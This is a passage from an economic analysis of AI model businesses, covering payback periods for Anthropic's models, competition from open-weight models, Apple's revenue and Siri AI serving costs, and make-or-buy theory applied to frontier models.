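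But retention figures can fail to show that a customer is starting to leave. If a company spends $1 million on Claude one year and $3 million the next, while its spending on rival models goes from nothing to $6 million, Anthropic records a threefold increase even though its share of that customer's AI spending has fallen from all to a third. Anthropic's lead is also recent. It passed OpenAI in number of business customers only in April, according to payments data that Axios cites from Ramp, a corporate card issuer. A separate Axios article, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), warned that Anthropic's lead could be "fleeting", pointing to Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI.

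### A payback model

A simple model shows how much depends on the length of a model's commercial life. Let *C* be the cost of developing an AI model and *M* its gross profit in the first month, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving customers. Suppose that this profit halves every *h* months. After *t* months, the monthly gross profit is

*M* × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Adding this up over the model's whole life gives

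lifetime gross profit = *M* × *h* / ln 2,

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The model pays for itself if this is at least *C*, which means that *h* must be at least *C* × ln 2 / *M*.

Suppose a hypothetical model costs $5 billion to develop and earns a gross profit of $1 billion in its first month. If it kept earning that much each month, the developer would recover its money in five months.

| Profit halves every | Lifetime gross profit | After development cost | Time to recover the cost |
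|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $17.3 billion | +$12.3 billion | 5.9 months |
| 6 months | $8.7 billion | +$3.7 billion | 7.5 months |
| 4 months | $5.8 billion | +$0.8 billion | 11.6 months |
| 3 months | $4.3 billion | −$0.7 billion | never |

The model breaks even at a half-life of about 3.5 months. Near that point, small changes in the half-life have a large effect on profit. If the half-life shrinks from six months to four, lifetime gross profit falls by a third, but profit after the development cost falls by almost 80 percent. A price war would reduce profit further by also lowering *M*.

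The half-life estimated earlier for Anthropic's older models was between four months and a year. Across that range, the return could be almost anywhere from meagre to excellent. The estimate is also for revenue, not profit, and it includes customers who moved to Anthropic's own new models. Real sales don't decline this smoothly either. They usually grow for a while after launch and may then drop suddenly when a competitor releases something better.

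The same formula gives a rough estimate of what Anthropic would earn if it stopped developing models. Its revenue in the third quarter was about $5.7 billion a month. If that halved every six months, the company would collect about $49 billion in total. It has committed to pay about $70 billion for compute in the next twelve months, and its revenue would need a half-life of nearly nine months just to cover that first year of payments. Anthropic has enough cash to survive for some time, but it signed those contracts expecting to keep growing, which it can't do by selling ageing models.

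### Profitable models in a company that loses money

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that an AI company's business can be healthy even while the company loses money. In his example, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion on a successor, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the company spends $10 billion on the next one. The company's annual loss grows from $100 million to $800 million and then to $8 billion, even though each model that has gone on sale has earned twice what it cost.

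Write *r* for what a model earns over its life, divided by its own cost, and *g* for the cost of the next model divided by the cost of this one. For every dollar that the company spent on its current model, it takes in *r* dollars and spends *g* dollars on the successor. The company as a whole makes money if

*r* > *g*.

In Amodei's example, *r* is 2 and *g* is 10. If the company slowed the growth of its training budget enough for *g* to fall below 2, it would become profitable even if no model earned a better return.

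Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 fit this description. Its operating profit before research computing was nearly $6 billion, more than four times what it had spent on research computing a year earlier. It probably spent much more in the second half of 2025, but the models on sale in early 2026 still seem to have comfortably repaid their development costs. This was a favourable period to test, though, because Anthropic was growing so fast that almost any past spending would look small by comparison.

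Slower growth weakens the argument, since each model must earn more than the last to justify its higher cost. Suppose *r* starts at 1.73, as in the payback example with a six-month half-life, and each new model costs 50 percent more than the one before but earns only 25 percent more. The return drops to 1.44 for the second model, 1.20 for the third and 1.00 for the fourth, which breaks even, and the fifth loses money.

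Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and it may have slowed further since. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a data provider's profile of the company, estimates that annualised revenue rose 23 percent in roughly three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Even at 23 percent a quarter, revenue would more than double in a year, so Anthropic isn't close to the situation in this example. But its computing costs rose by about 80 percent in the third quarter, much faster than its revenue.

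A shorter commercial life hurts the company more directly. The next table uses the same illustrative $5 billion model and shows what the company has left after paying for the model's successor.

| Cost of the next model | Profit halves every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | +$3.7 billion | +$0.8 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| $7.5 billion | +$1.2 billion | −$1.7 billion | −$3.2 billion |
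| $10 billion | −$1.3 billion | −$4.2 billion | −$5.7 billion |

With a six-month half-life and a $10 billion successor, the company loses $1.3 billion even though its current model has earned $3.7 billion more than it cost. Amodei has this situation in mind, and spending less on the successor would prevent the loss. With a three-month half-life, the company loses money even if the successor costs no more than the current model. Holding back on spending then helps only if new models become cheaper to develop.

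The period in which a model earns money may well get shorter. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals without such AI. In the amended filing, Rijo reports, Anthropic adds that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Faster research would make models outdated sooner, including Anthropic's own. It might also make them cheaper to develop, so profits could rise or fall.

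Treating each model as a separate business can also credit a new model with revenue that the company would have earned without it. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for an old model and then switches to the new one at the same price. Amodei's method credits the new model with $100. But the new model adds nothing if she would otherwise have kept the old one, and the full $100 if she would have gone to a competitor. Economists call this the replacement effect. A company without competitors gains less from improving its product, because it mostly replaces its own sales. For Anthropic, much of the return on a new model is revenue that it would have lost to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model. That is a good reason to build the model, but some of the apparent profit on new investment is existing revenue that the company spent money to keep.

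### Are models becoming interchangeable?

Kedrosky expects developers' ability to charge premium prices for their latest models to "decline sharply" as models converge. The short lead over open-weight competitors supports his prediction, and so does the price gap. Customers can get almost the same score for 30 percent of the price of Fable 5, so they need some other reason to pay full price.

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues instead that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and its writer still pays for the most intelligent model despite the progress of open ones. Open models later make each task much cheaper, but by then the best closed models can do new ones. If this is right, open models can stay four months behind forever without destroying the leaders' business.

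Much of the disagreement goes away if one looks at particular tasks. Suppose that a task is worth *v* to a customer if the model gets it right. The best model succeeds with probability *a* and costs *p*, while a cheaper one succeeds with probability *b* and costs *q*. The customer should pay for the best model if

(*a* − *b*) × *v* > *p* − *q*.

Suppose a software repair is worth $200. If the best model succeeds 80 percent of the time for $6 and a cheaper one succeeds 70 percent of the time for $1.80, the better model adds $20 of expected value for an extra $4.20, so it is worth buying. Suppose also that sorting an email correctly is worth 50 cents. If the best model gets it right 99 percent of the time for 15.6 cents and the cheaper one 98 percent of the time for 4.7 cents, the improvement is worth half a cent and costs almost 11 cents. The difference between the same two models can therefore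 matter a lot for one job and very little for another, even within one company.

Mozilla tries to locate the boundary with data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. It finds that closed models can handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, and that open models reach the same length about 4.4 months later. Mozilla concludes that either kind will do for tasks under eight hours. That goes too far, because METR counts a model as capable of a task length when it succeeds half the time, and a customer may pay a good deal to raise a 60 percent success rate to 80 percent. But Mozilla is broadly right that only the leading models are good enough for some difficult work, and that the tasks requiring them get longer every few months.

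Mozilla also finds that the length of the tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would match closed ones in about eleven months. That forecast is doubtful because many open-weight developers learn from the leaders' published work and train on their models' outputs, which helps them catch up much more than it helps them overtake.

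Many customers seem to want a recent model that is good enough for difficult work at a tolerable price, and to buy the most capable one only for the hardest jobs. Among companies that use Ramp's cards, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 percent of spending on Anthropic's models in July, while the more capable Fable ranked below even Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model with 8.3 percent. Willison thinks Fable's price put customers off. Its data-retention rules may have too.

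On balance, the evidence so far favours Interconnects over Kedrosky. If models were interchangeable for most paid work, a 70 percent price gap should have forced price cuts much larger than 3 percent in a quarter, and revenue should not have concentrated so heavily in the newest models. But the evidence covers only a few quarters, during which companies were using AI for more and more tasks. Customers who are busy finding new uses may not look closely at what the old ones cost. If they run out of new uses, or if the next models add little practical value, they will have time to compare prices.

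### Could a company live a few months behind?

If the lead lasts only a few months, a developer might let others pay to develop the best model and follow with a cheaper one. Suppose the leader charges $10 for some amount of work and spends $1.50 serving it, roughly Anthropic's ratio in the first half of 2026. Its gross profit is $8.50. A follower that charges $3 and has the same serving cost makes a gross profit of $1.50. Its price is 70 percent lower than the leader's, but its gross profit is 82 percent lower because it pays just as much for chips.

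At equal sales and with the same half-life, the follower can therefore afford to spend only about 18 percent as much as the leader. In the earlier example with a six-month half-life, the leader breaks even on a model that costs $8.7 billion and the follower on one that costs $1.5 billion. Following is viable if the follower can reach the same capability for less than about a sixth of what the leader spent, or if its model is much cheaper to run. Both are possible because the follower knows which methods worked, avoids some failed experiments, and can buy newer chips.

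A follower would still have competitors. Several companies can follow at the same time, and when one of them publishes its weights, cloud providers can sell the model without having to recover its development cost. The price then approaches the cost of serving, $1.50 in this example, and leaves nothing for the company that trained the model. A follower that keeps its weights private also has to beat the next open release, which might be only weeks away.

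Anthropic and OpenAI would find it especially hard to change course. Each can fall slightly behind for a quarter, as Anthropic did in the summer, because customers expect it to catch up. But a company that stayed behind would have to charge less, and Anthropic has agreed to buy so much compute that probably only a leader's revenue could cover it. A company that has another source of income and no such contracts has more freedom. Amazon could release Ergo's weights when the model was almost six months behind the frontier because the company earns money by renting out computers, including to people who run other companies' models.

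## How does a device maker earn its money, and what does AI add to it?

Apple's main income doesn't depend on having the best model. Its revenue was $479 billion in the fiscal year that ended on 26 September 2026, and more than half came from the iPhone. In the table below, the iPhone total comes from Evans's *Apple Q4 financials* (2026), and the services total comes from GadgetBond's *Apple Services reaches new all-time revenue high* (2026). The other rows are sums of the first nine months, from Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026), and the final quarter.

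| Business | Revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $254.1 billion | 53% |
| Services | $123.3 billion | 26% |
| Mac | $37.9 billion | 8% |
| Wearables, home products and accessories | $35.6 billion | 7% |
| iPad | $27.9 billion | 6% |

Apple's services, which include the App Store, iCloud storage, repair cover, advertising, payments, music and television, are much more profitable than its devices. In the first nine months of the year, Apple took in $91.7 billion from services and spent $21.8 billion supplying them, a gross margin of 76 percent, compared with 40 percent on products. Services brought in a quarter of the revenue but 39 percent of the gross profit. Including the final quarter, when gross profit was $54.8 billion (Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion*), the whole company's gross margin for the year was 49 percent.

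Apple spent $45.8 billion on research and development, 32 percent more than the year before. That total covers chips, phones and everything else as well as AI. *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a MacRumors report that Apple's chief financial officer, Kevan Parekh, said in April that AI investment would come on top of planned product spending. Even so, Apple spent less than 10 cents of each dollar of revenue on research and development, compared with about 60 cents at Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

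Apple's capital expenditure fell from $12.7 billion to $9 billion, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026), which draws on an analysis by The Motley Fool. Apple's free cash flow, the cash its business generated after paying for capital expenditure, was $136.1 billion, and it returned about $102 billion to shareholders in dividends and share buybacks. That would have paid for all the compute Anthropic has committed to buy in the next twelve months, with more than $30 billion left over. Apple could afford to train a frontier model if it expected a good return.

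As with Anthropic, the capital expenditure figure leaves out rented computers. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told investors in July that the company uses both its own data centres and other companies' clouds, and that some AI spending appears in operating expenses and cost of sales. *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026) has the full transcript.

### What a better assistant could be worth

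Apple has to recover the cost of a better Siri through the rest of its business. People might replace their phones sooner or be less likely to switch to Android. Apple might also charge more for the phone, sell larger AI allowances, or get people to use more of its other services. The table roughly estimates what each could be worth. The changes in it are invented, and the calculations assume that iPhones earn the same 40 percent margin as Apple's products overall.

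| Hypothetical change | Extra gross profit a year |
|---|---|
| Owners replace iPhones every 3.5 years instead of every 4 | $14.5 billion |
| iPhone prices rise by 2 percent with no loss of sales | $5.1 billion |
| 100 million people pay $5 a month for more AI use | $6 billion, before server costs |
| One percent of customers stay who would have left | $2 billion |
| People spend 2 percent more on services | $1.9 billion |

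Faster replacement is worth the most, but only if customers keep replacing their devices sooner. If a new assistant persuades someone to buy a $1,000 phone six months early, Apple gets its $400 of gross profit six months sooner. It doesn't sell an extra phone unless the buyer also replaces the next one early. A burst of sales after a launch can therefore look like growth when it consists of purchases that customers would otherwise have made the following year.

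Keeping customers looks less valuable in the table because the change shown there is so small. If a much better assistant on Android led 10 percent of iPhone owners to switch, Apple would lose roughly $20 billion of gross profit a year. A device maker may therefore lose a lot from having a bad assistant, even if it would gain little from having the best one.

### Do AI features sell phones?

Surveys by the technology site CNET suggest that few people buy a phone for its AI. In 2024, 18 percent of American smartphone owners counted AI features among their main reasons to upgrade, and in 2025 only 11 percent did. Price, battery life and storage all mattered to more people. But both surveys came before the new Siri, and people are not good at predicting how much they will want something they haven't used.

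Apple's sales while that Siri was delayed are better evidence. Apple announced a more personal Siri in June 2024, postponed it in March 2025 and released the Siri AI beta only in September 2026. In the last three months of 2025, iPhone revenue was $85.3 billion, up 23 percent from $69.1 billion a year earlier, according to Apple's *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements*. Growth for the whole fiscal year was 21 percent, and Siri AI was available for less than two weeks of that year. In the spring quarter, more people upgraded their iPhones than in any previous spring, and the number of iPhones in use reached a record. Customers were evidently not leaving in large numbers because of the old Siri.

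Apple's results in China show even more clearly that a phone can sell very well without AI. Apple did not receive approval to offer even the original features of Apple Intelligence, its earlier set of AI tools, in mainland China until July 2026, and most customers in Greater China had none of its new AI features. Yet Greater China was Apple's fastest-growing region, with revenue up 28 percent over the year, compared with 15 percent for the company as a whole. Demand there may have been recovering from weak earlier years, so the comparison doesn't mean that AI puts buyers off.

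With a better Siri, sales might still have grown faster, by, say, 25 percent instead of 21. Some buyers may have chosen a recent iPhone because Apple had promised that the new Siri would run on it. iPhone owners could also install ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so they didn't have to give up good AI to keep their phones. This last point matters most for Apple's strategy, because it means that other companies' models were protecting iPhone sales at no cost to Apple. That protection would end if the best assistant came only with a competing device, or needed access to apps and personal data that only the phone's maker can give.

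How much a new assistant can speed up phone replacement also depends on how many people already own a phone that can run it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Apple's executives wouldn't give that number or say when they expected a return on AI investment. Kevan Parekh said only that the number was "growing". If most owners already have a suitable phone, Siri AI gives them a reason to stay with Apple but not to buy a new phone.

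Mac revenue rose by 29 percent in the spring quarter, and Cook said that customers were using Mac minis to run AI agents and linking Mac Studios to run large models locally. He gave no sales figures for either use. Snell (2026) reports in *He admit it!* that Apple named the MacBook Pro and the inexpensive MacBook Neo as the main causes of the Mac's later growth, and schools have bought the Neo in bulk to replace Chromebooks. AI probably explains some of the rise, but not most of it. Much of the AI that does sell Macs comes from models published by other developers, so Apple benefits whenever one of them releases a better open-weight model that runs on a Mac.

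Apple also raised prices in 2026, but it did so because memory chips had become more expensive, partly due to demand from AI data centres. Cook called the shortage a "hundred-year flood" and said Apple had raised prices reluctantly. Since its margin fell at the same time, the increases don't show that customers will pay more for AI. So far, the AI boom has raised the cost of an iPhone more than the price Apple can charge for it.

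The next few quarters should be more informative, because Siri AI is available in the United States but not in China, or on iPhones in the European Union. If AI sells phones, American sales should grow faster relative to sales in those places than they did before the launch. The Christmas quarter will be a poor test, though, because Apple expects supply limits to hold back its total revenue. It cannot make enough Macs and iPads to meet demand, so a better assistant can't increase their sales.

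### One sale, years of requests

When Apple sold a phone, it collected the full price up front, and an owner who kept the phone for six years cost the company little more than one who kept it for three. AI answers that come from servers add a continuing cost, because each request uses a chip that Apple owns or rents, and the owner has already paid.

Rijo (2026), in *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%*, reports that Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day. That figure includes the old Siri, and many of the requests are simple enough for a phone to handle alone. Apple hasn't disclosed the number of Siri AI users, its spending on servers or Google's share of the computing.

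The possible bill therefore varies widely. A short request like the one priced earlier costs 3.6 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's list price. It might cost about half a cent to serve, since Anthropic's serving costs were about 15 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Many of Apple's models are smaller, and a request to one of them might cost a tenth of a cent.

| Cost per server request | 10 percent of Siri requests go to servers | 50 percent go to servers |
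|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | $0.1 billion a year | $0.5 billion a year |
| 0.5 cents | $0.5 billion a year | $2.3 billion a year |
| 3.6 cents | $3.3 billion a year | $16.4 billion a year |

At half a cent, Apple could easily pay the bill out of its roughly $94 billion of annual gross profit from services. The bill in the last row would be a serious expense and would give Apple a strong reason to use cheaper models. These numbers are also based on current Siri use, and a good assistant will get more requests, and longer ones. A task with several steps across different apps may use many times as many tokens as a single question.

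The cost per user also varies widely around the average. Suppose someone buys a $1,000 iPhone, on which Apple makes $400, and keeps it for four years. If she sends five requests a day to the servers at half a cent each, they cost Apple about $37 in total. At 55 requests a day, they cost about $400, which is all that Apple made on the phone. At 100 a day, they cost $730, or $330 more than Apple made.

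Running the model on the phone avoids this cost, and if the model needs a recent chip, it also gives people a reason to buy a newer phone. Cook called the ability to handle some requests on the device "a competitive weapon". Apple therefore has good reason to improve small models, even if it buys the largest ones from another company. A model developer that charges by the token has less to gain from moving work onto hardware its customers already own.

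### What Apple told investors on 2 November

When Apple reported its results, Kevan Parekh said that the cloud costs of Siri AI would go into the cost of sales for services. Apple will also record part of the revenue from each device gradually over the device's life, as it already does for Maps, the older Siri and free iCloud storage. Snell quotes Parekh as saying that both changes would affect the gross margin.

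Suppose Apple sells a phone for $1,000, assigns $40 of the price to Siri AI and expects the owner to keep the phone for four years. It records $960 at once and $10 in each of the four years. Apple's cash is unaffected, because the customer still pays $1,000 on the first day. The method records some of the income in the same years as the server costs it is meant to cover. It also makes the first quarter look a little worse, because Apple defers $40 on each new phone and records only a small part of it by the end of the quarter.

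In past annual reports, Apple has counted this kind of deferred income as services revenue. If it does the same with Siri AI, the services margin could fall even if gross profit doesn't. For example, if Siri AI added $4 billion of deferred revenue a year and cost $4 billion to run, services would make the same gross profit, but investors would see the margin fall from 76 percent to about 74 percent because revenue would be larger.

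Apple expects a company-wide margin of 45 to 46 percent in the December quarter. The September figure was 47.9 percent, or about 46.9 percent without a one-off benefit that Apple attributes to tariff refunds. The middle of the forecast is 1.4 percentage points below that adjusted figure, a drop worth about $2.2 billion on the revenue Apple expects. Snell attributes the whole drop to memory prices, while Evans lists the Siri AI rollout as a second cause. Apple hasn't published the split, but Evans is probably right that Siri contributes something, given what Kevan Parekh said about margins. Memory probably accounts for most of the drop.

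Apple also plans to recover some of the cost from heavy users. Siri AI has a daily limit on features that run in the cloud, and subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage plan, get a higher one. Cook described the idea in July as letting people "buy up the stack", but he said the balance between server costs and this new income was still uncertain. The paid allowance gives Siri something like a price for the first time, though only for users who reach the free limit. Apple can also set the free limit low enough to cap the server costs from any one phone.

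Charging for AI could bring in a substantial sum without changing Apple much. If 100 million people paid $5 a month, as in the earlier table, Apple would earn $6 billion a year. That is close to the $6.9 billion that Anthropic earned from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026, but it would be 1.3 percent of Apple's revenue. Even Apple may find it hard to tell how many subscribers are paying for AI, because it sells iCloud+ as a bundle that now includes Apple TV and the games service Apple Arcade in 100 countries.

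### What Google pays for searches

A device maker can also charge other companies for access to its users. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, the browser on every iPhone. It paid $20 billion in 2022, according to court records from the American government's antitrust case against Google. Kevin Murphy, an economist who testified for Google in 2023, disclosed that Apple receives 36 percent of Google's advertising revenue from searches in Safari.

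The payment was $20 billion in 2022, about a quarter of Apple's services revenue that year. It adds more to profit than other revenue of the same size because Apple has almost no direct costs in earning it. Even if the payment has not grown since then, it still provides about a fifth of the gross profit from services.

An assistant could reduce this income. Suppose a Safari search for running shoes earns Google 5 cents from advertisers, of which Apple gets 1.8 cents. If the owner asks Siri instead and a server answers, Apple loses the 1.8 cents and pays perhaps half a cent for the computing. If a tenth of the advertising revenue from Safari searches disappeared this way, Apple would lose $2 billion a year at the 2022 level, nearly all of it profit. Most questions to an assistant are not about anything an advertiser would pay for, so Apple would lose no search income on those. Apple could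 also put its own advertising or paid links into Siri's answers.

In May 2025, Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified that searches in Safari had fallen in April for the first time, and he attributed the drop to people using AI. Google replied that total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Apple stood to benefit if the court believed that AI had made search competitive, because that would weaken the case for banning Google's payments for default placement. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from making exclusive deals but allowed the payments to continue.

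Apple's results since then don't show a collapse. It reported record advertising revenue in the September quarter of 2026, and its advertising category has traditionally included search payments. But services revenue grew by only 9.8 percent, the slowest rate in three years, and Apple expects 8 to 9 percent in the December quarter. Evans attributes the slowdown to exchange rates and "third-party licensing". In its filings, Apple describes its income from search companies as licensing revenue, so Google's payments may be growing more slowly, although other licences could be responsible.

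### The App Store's share of AI subscriptions

Apple also takes a commission when people buy digital goods or subscriptions inside an iPhone app. The standard rate has long been 30 percent. Small developers pay 15 percent, and the rate on a subscription falls to 15 percent after the first year. The commission doesn't apply to physical goods or to services such as taxi rides.

At these rates, if someone subscribes to a $20-a-month AI app through the App Store, Apple keeps $72 in the first year and $36 in each later year. The developer pays for the model and the servers out of the rest. If the same person used Siri AI for free instead, Apple would earn no commission and its server costs would rise. As long as that person keeps buying iPhones, Apple may earn more if they prefer a competitor's assistant to its own.

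Developers can avoid the commission by selling subscriptions on their own websites. In the United States, a court ruling in a case brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, lets apps link to those sites and limits what Apple can charge when they do. On a call in July, Apple said that the ruling was still affecting the App Store and that the Supreme Court would hear its appeal. An analyst asked whether AI was also drawing people's time away from other apps. Kevan Parekh didn't answer directly. He mentioned weak sales of mobile games, the court ruling and changes to the store's terms in some countries, and said the App Store had still set a record for the June quarter.

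## When does it pay to buy a frontier model instead of building one?

A better Siri could be worth billions of dollars a year to Apple, whoever trains the model behind it. Economists call the choice between making an input and buying it the make-or-buy decision. Under most of their theories, a company like Apple is better off buying and one like Anthropic is better off building, though under some, Apple also has reasons to worry about its supplier.

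### The cost of dealing with a supplier

A specialist can usually make an input more cheaply than its customers can, because it spreads its costs over all of them. Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that companies still make some things themselves because using a market has its own costs. A buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract that allows for whatever might happen later. By this argument, a company should do the work itself when its managers can organise it for less than the purchase price plus these transaction costs.

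Transaction costs are highest when one side must invest in something worth much less outside the relationship. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, calls such investments specific assets. If a phone maker spends $1 billion fitting a supplier's model to its phones and $800 million of that work would also suit another model, only $200 million is specific. When the contract comes up for renewal, the supplier can ask for up to $200 million more before switching becomes cheaper for the phone maker. If none of the work would suit another model, that limit rises to $1 billion. A longer contract postpones the problem, but nobody drafting one can foresee what models will be able to do in five years.

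Ordinary access to a model requires little investment tied to one supplier, because developers publish their prices and a program can connect to a different model in minutes. Apple's arrangement involves more such investment, since Apple runs four of its five models on its own chips. But its privacy servers and the software that lets a model use apps would probably work with any supplier's model, so Apple could keep using much of what it built if it switched.

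Anthropic would be in a far worse position as a buyer. Its researchers' knowledge and training software are worth most when it makes its own models. If it bought from OpenAI, it would also depend on a direct competitor for its main product.

The supplier may also be the one taking the risk. In the 1980s, Apple wanted Canon to supply copier parts for the LaserWriter printer. Canon agreed only after Apple contracted to pay for a certain number of copier engines, according to Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper. A model developer could ask for a similar guarantee before designing a model around one company's phones.

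### Who profits when others can copy the model?

EMI, a British company, invented the CT scanner and began selling it in the United States in 1973. General Electric started taking orders for its own scanner three years later. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead, first to Technicare and then to General Electric, and it soon left the business. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979.

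Teece attributes such failures to two conditions. Competitors could copy the scanner because patents gave it only limited protection. Hospitals also needed training, maintenance and a supplier they trusted, which General Electric could offer but EMI could not. Teece calls these complementary assets. Some are generic, such as factory equipment that can make many kinds of running shoe. Others are specialised, meaning they depend on the invention or it depends on them. When an invention is easy to copy and the specialised assets are scarce, the owners of those assets can take most of the profit.

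Frontier models are fairly easy to copy by this standard, because open-weight developers match their scores within about two to six months. Apple owns the phones and the operating system and controls access to the user's mail and calendar, so it can let developers compete to supply the model. A developer in EMI's position should acquire specialised assets of its own, or a minority stake in them if it is short of cash. Anthropic has done something like this with Claude Code, which customers have built into their procedures for testing and releasing software.

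The comparison with EMI is weaker for ordinary conversations with a chatbot. Hospitals needed engineers to maintain their scanners, but anyone with a phone can download ChatGPT or Claude, so Apple doesn't control a scarce asset for those conversations. It does for requests like the hotel search, which need access to several apps and to personal data. Teece's theory therefore implies that Apple has a strong position in only part of the market for assistants.

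### Cheap models and the history of the IBM PC

A device maker also gains when it can buy models cheaply. In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky advises companies to turn the complements of their products into commodities, meaning nearly identical products that competing sellers offer at close to cost. According to *Laws of Tech*, the idea probably came from Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's book *Information Rules* (1999).

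A customer might be willing to pay $1,200 in total for a phone and four years of AI assistance. If the assistance costs $400, the phone can sell for at most $800. If competition cuts that cost to $100, the phone can sell for up to $1,100, so the phone maker gains up to $300 per customer without training a model. Anthropic would rather have phones and chips be cheap and interchangeable and its own model be irreplaceable.

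IBM's experience with the personal computer shows how buying a key component can go wrong. IBM used standard parts and published how they connected, so other companies could make cheap accessories. It also licensed its operating system from Microsoft, which deliberately kept the right to license the system to others. Hundreds of manufacturers then copied the computer and bought the same operating system. Computers became a commodity with thin margins, while Microsoft made more money with every machine sold. Teece, writing in the 1980s, counted the Microsoft deal as a successful partnership because it helped IBM bring its computer to market on time. The deal did help with the launch, but the operating system turned out to be the most valuable part of the computer, and IBM had bought it from another company.

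Apple can change the model behind Siri without asking anyone to rewrite an app, because programmers write for iOS, which Apple owns. Most Siri users also don't know whose model answers them. Microsoft's MS-DOS was hard to replace because people had written so many programs for it. A frontier model could become hard for Apple to replace too if programmers began to design their apps around one developer's assistant, or if users stored years of conversations and preferences in an assistant that Apple didn't control.

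Spolsky also warns that hardware companies find it very hard to turn software into a commodity, because even tiny differences make programs unpleasant to swap. He could easily move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell, but he stayed with his old browser partly because he was used to one keyboard shortcut. AI models fall between hard drives and browsers, because they are easy to connect but take some work to test. Apple doesn't have to create the competition itself, because open-weight developers and the cloud companies that host their models are already pushing prices down.

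### Does an established company have less to gain?

The replacement effect goes back to 1962, when the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does. A monopolist that earns $60 million a year from an old product and would earn $100 million from a new one gains only $40 million a year by inventing it. A newcomer whose invention makes the old product obsolete gains the full $100 million. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, points out that the result is less certain for new products than for cheaper ways of making old ones, because a monopolist may be able to sell the old and new products side by side to different customers.

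Gilbert and David Newbery had made a different objection in 1982. Arrow's monopolist keeps its old profit if it does nothing, but in practice a newcomer may invent the product first. Suppose the newcomer would then earn $40 million and the former monopolist only $30 million, because competition between them lowers prices. The newcomer would spend up to $40 million to win the race. The monopolist would spend up to $70 million, the difference between the $100 million it would earn by winning and the $30 million it would earn by losing. It therefore has a reason to outspend the newcomer, even though Arrow's replacement effect still applies.

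Apple could face the second situation if a rival phone had a much better assistant. But Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends the most is sure to win and that the winner can keep everyone else from using the invention. Neither is true of frontier models. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when success is uncertain and the invention makes the old product obsolete, the established company again invests less than its challenger.

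Gilbert and Newbery's result also requires that the winner cannot sell the invention. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if the winner can sell it, the company that develops the technology most efficiently always wins the race and nobody patents just to keep rivals out. This is close to Apple's situation, since Apple can use a model that Google develops. The case for Apple building its own model would be much stronger if the best developers stopped selling theirs to other phone makers.

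Anthropic has less existing profit to protect by standing still. If a rival's new model took most of its customers, its profit might fall from $60 million to $10 million. Earning $100 million from its own new model would then add $90 million, rather than the $40 million it would add if the old profit were safe. Competition therefore makes the replacement effect small for Anthropic, while Apple would probably keep selling most of its iPhones even if a rival released a new AI model.

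Even a company that plans to buy a model may want some researchers of its own. *Incumbency and R&D Incentives* (Gans and Stern, 2000) analyses a market in which newcomers can license their inventions to established companies. An established company can negotiate a better price if it can credibly threaten to imitate the invention. When it expects the licence to be cheap enough, it treats the newcomer's research as a substitute for its own. Apple could therefore have good reason to pay for a capable research team, even if that team never tries to build the best model.

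### Two profit margins on one product

Buying can also raise the price customers pay, because the supplier and the buyer each add a margin. Economists call this double marginalisation. Suppose a free AI service would attract 100 million customers, each extra dollar on the monthly price would drive away 1 million of them, and each customer costs $20 a month to serve.

A single company that owns both the model and the app would charge $60, serve 40 million customers and make a profit of $1.6 billion a month. If the two businesses are separate, the developer makes the most profit by charging the app company $60 per customer. The app company then charges $80 and serves only 20 million customers. The developer makes $800 million and the app company makes $400 million, so together they make $400 million less than the single company would, and each customer pays $20 more.

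The two companies can fix this without merging. The developer could charge the app company the $20 serving cost per customer, plus a fixed fee of $1 billion a month. The app company would then set its price at $60 and keep $600 million, leaving both companies better off. Since Siri users pay nothing per request, Apple would probably set tighter daily limits if it faced a high charge per request. A fixed licence for a model that Apple runs on servers it pays for avoids that problem. Competition between developers also helps by reducing the supplier's margin.

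### Better adaptation or freedom to switch

If a company merges with its model's developer, it no longer pays a fee for the model, but it can become tied to that model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* compares these two effects over two periods. In the first, the company (the deployer) adapts the only available model for its users. In the second, another developer offers a competing model at a low fee.

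The deployer chooses the quality of its product, *Q*, which also determines how much people use it. It earns θ for each unit of use and pays the developer a fee *w*. Its profit in the first period is

(θ − *w*) × *Q* − *cQ*² / (1 + η).

The last term is the cost of adapting the model. It rises faster than quality, at a rate set by *c*, and falls with η, which measures how much the developer publishes to make adaptation easier. The most profitable quality is

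*Q* = (1 + η)(θ − *w*) / (2*c*).

A lower fee leads to a better product because the deployer keeps more of what each improvement earns. A merger reduces the fee to zero.
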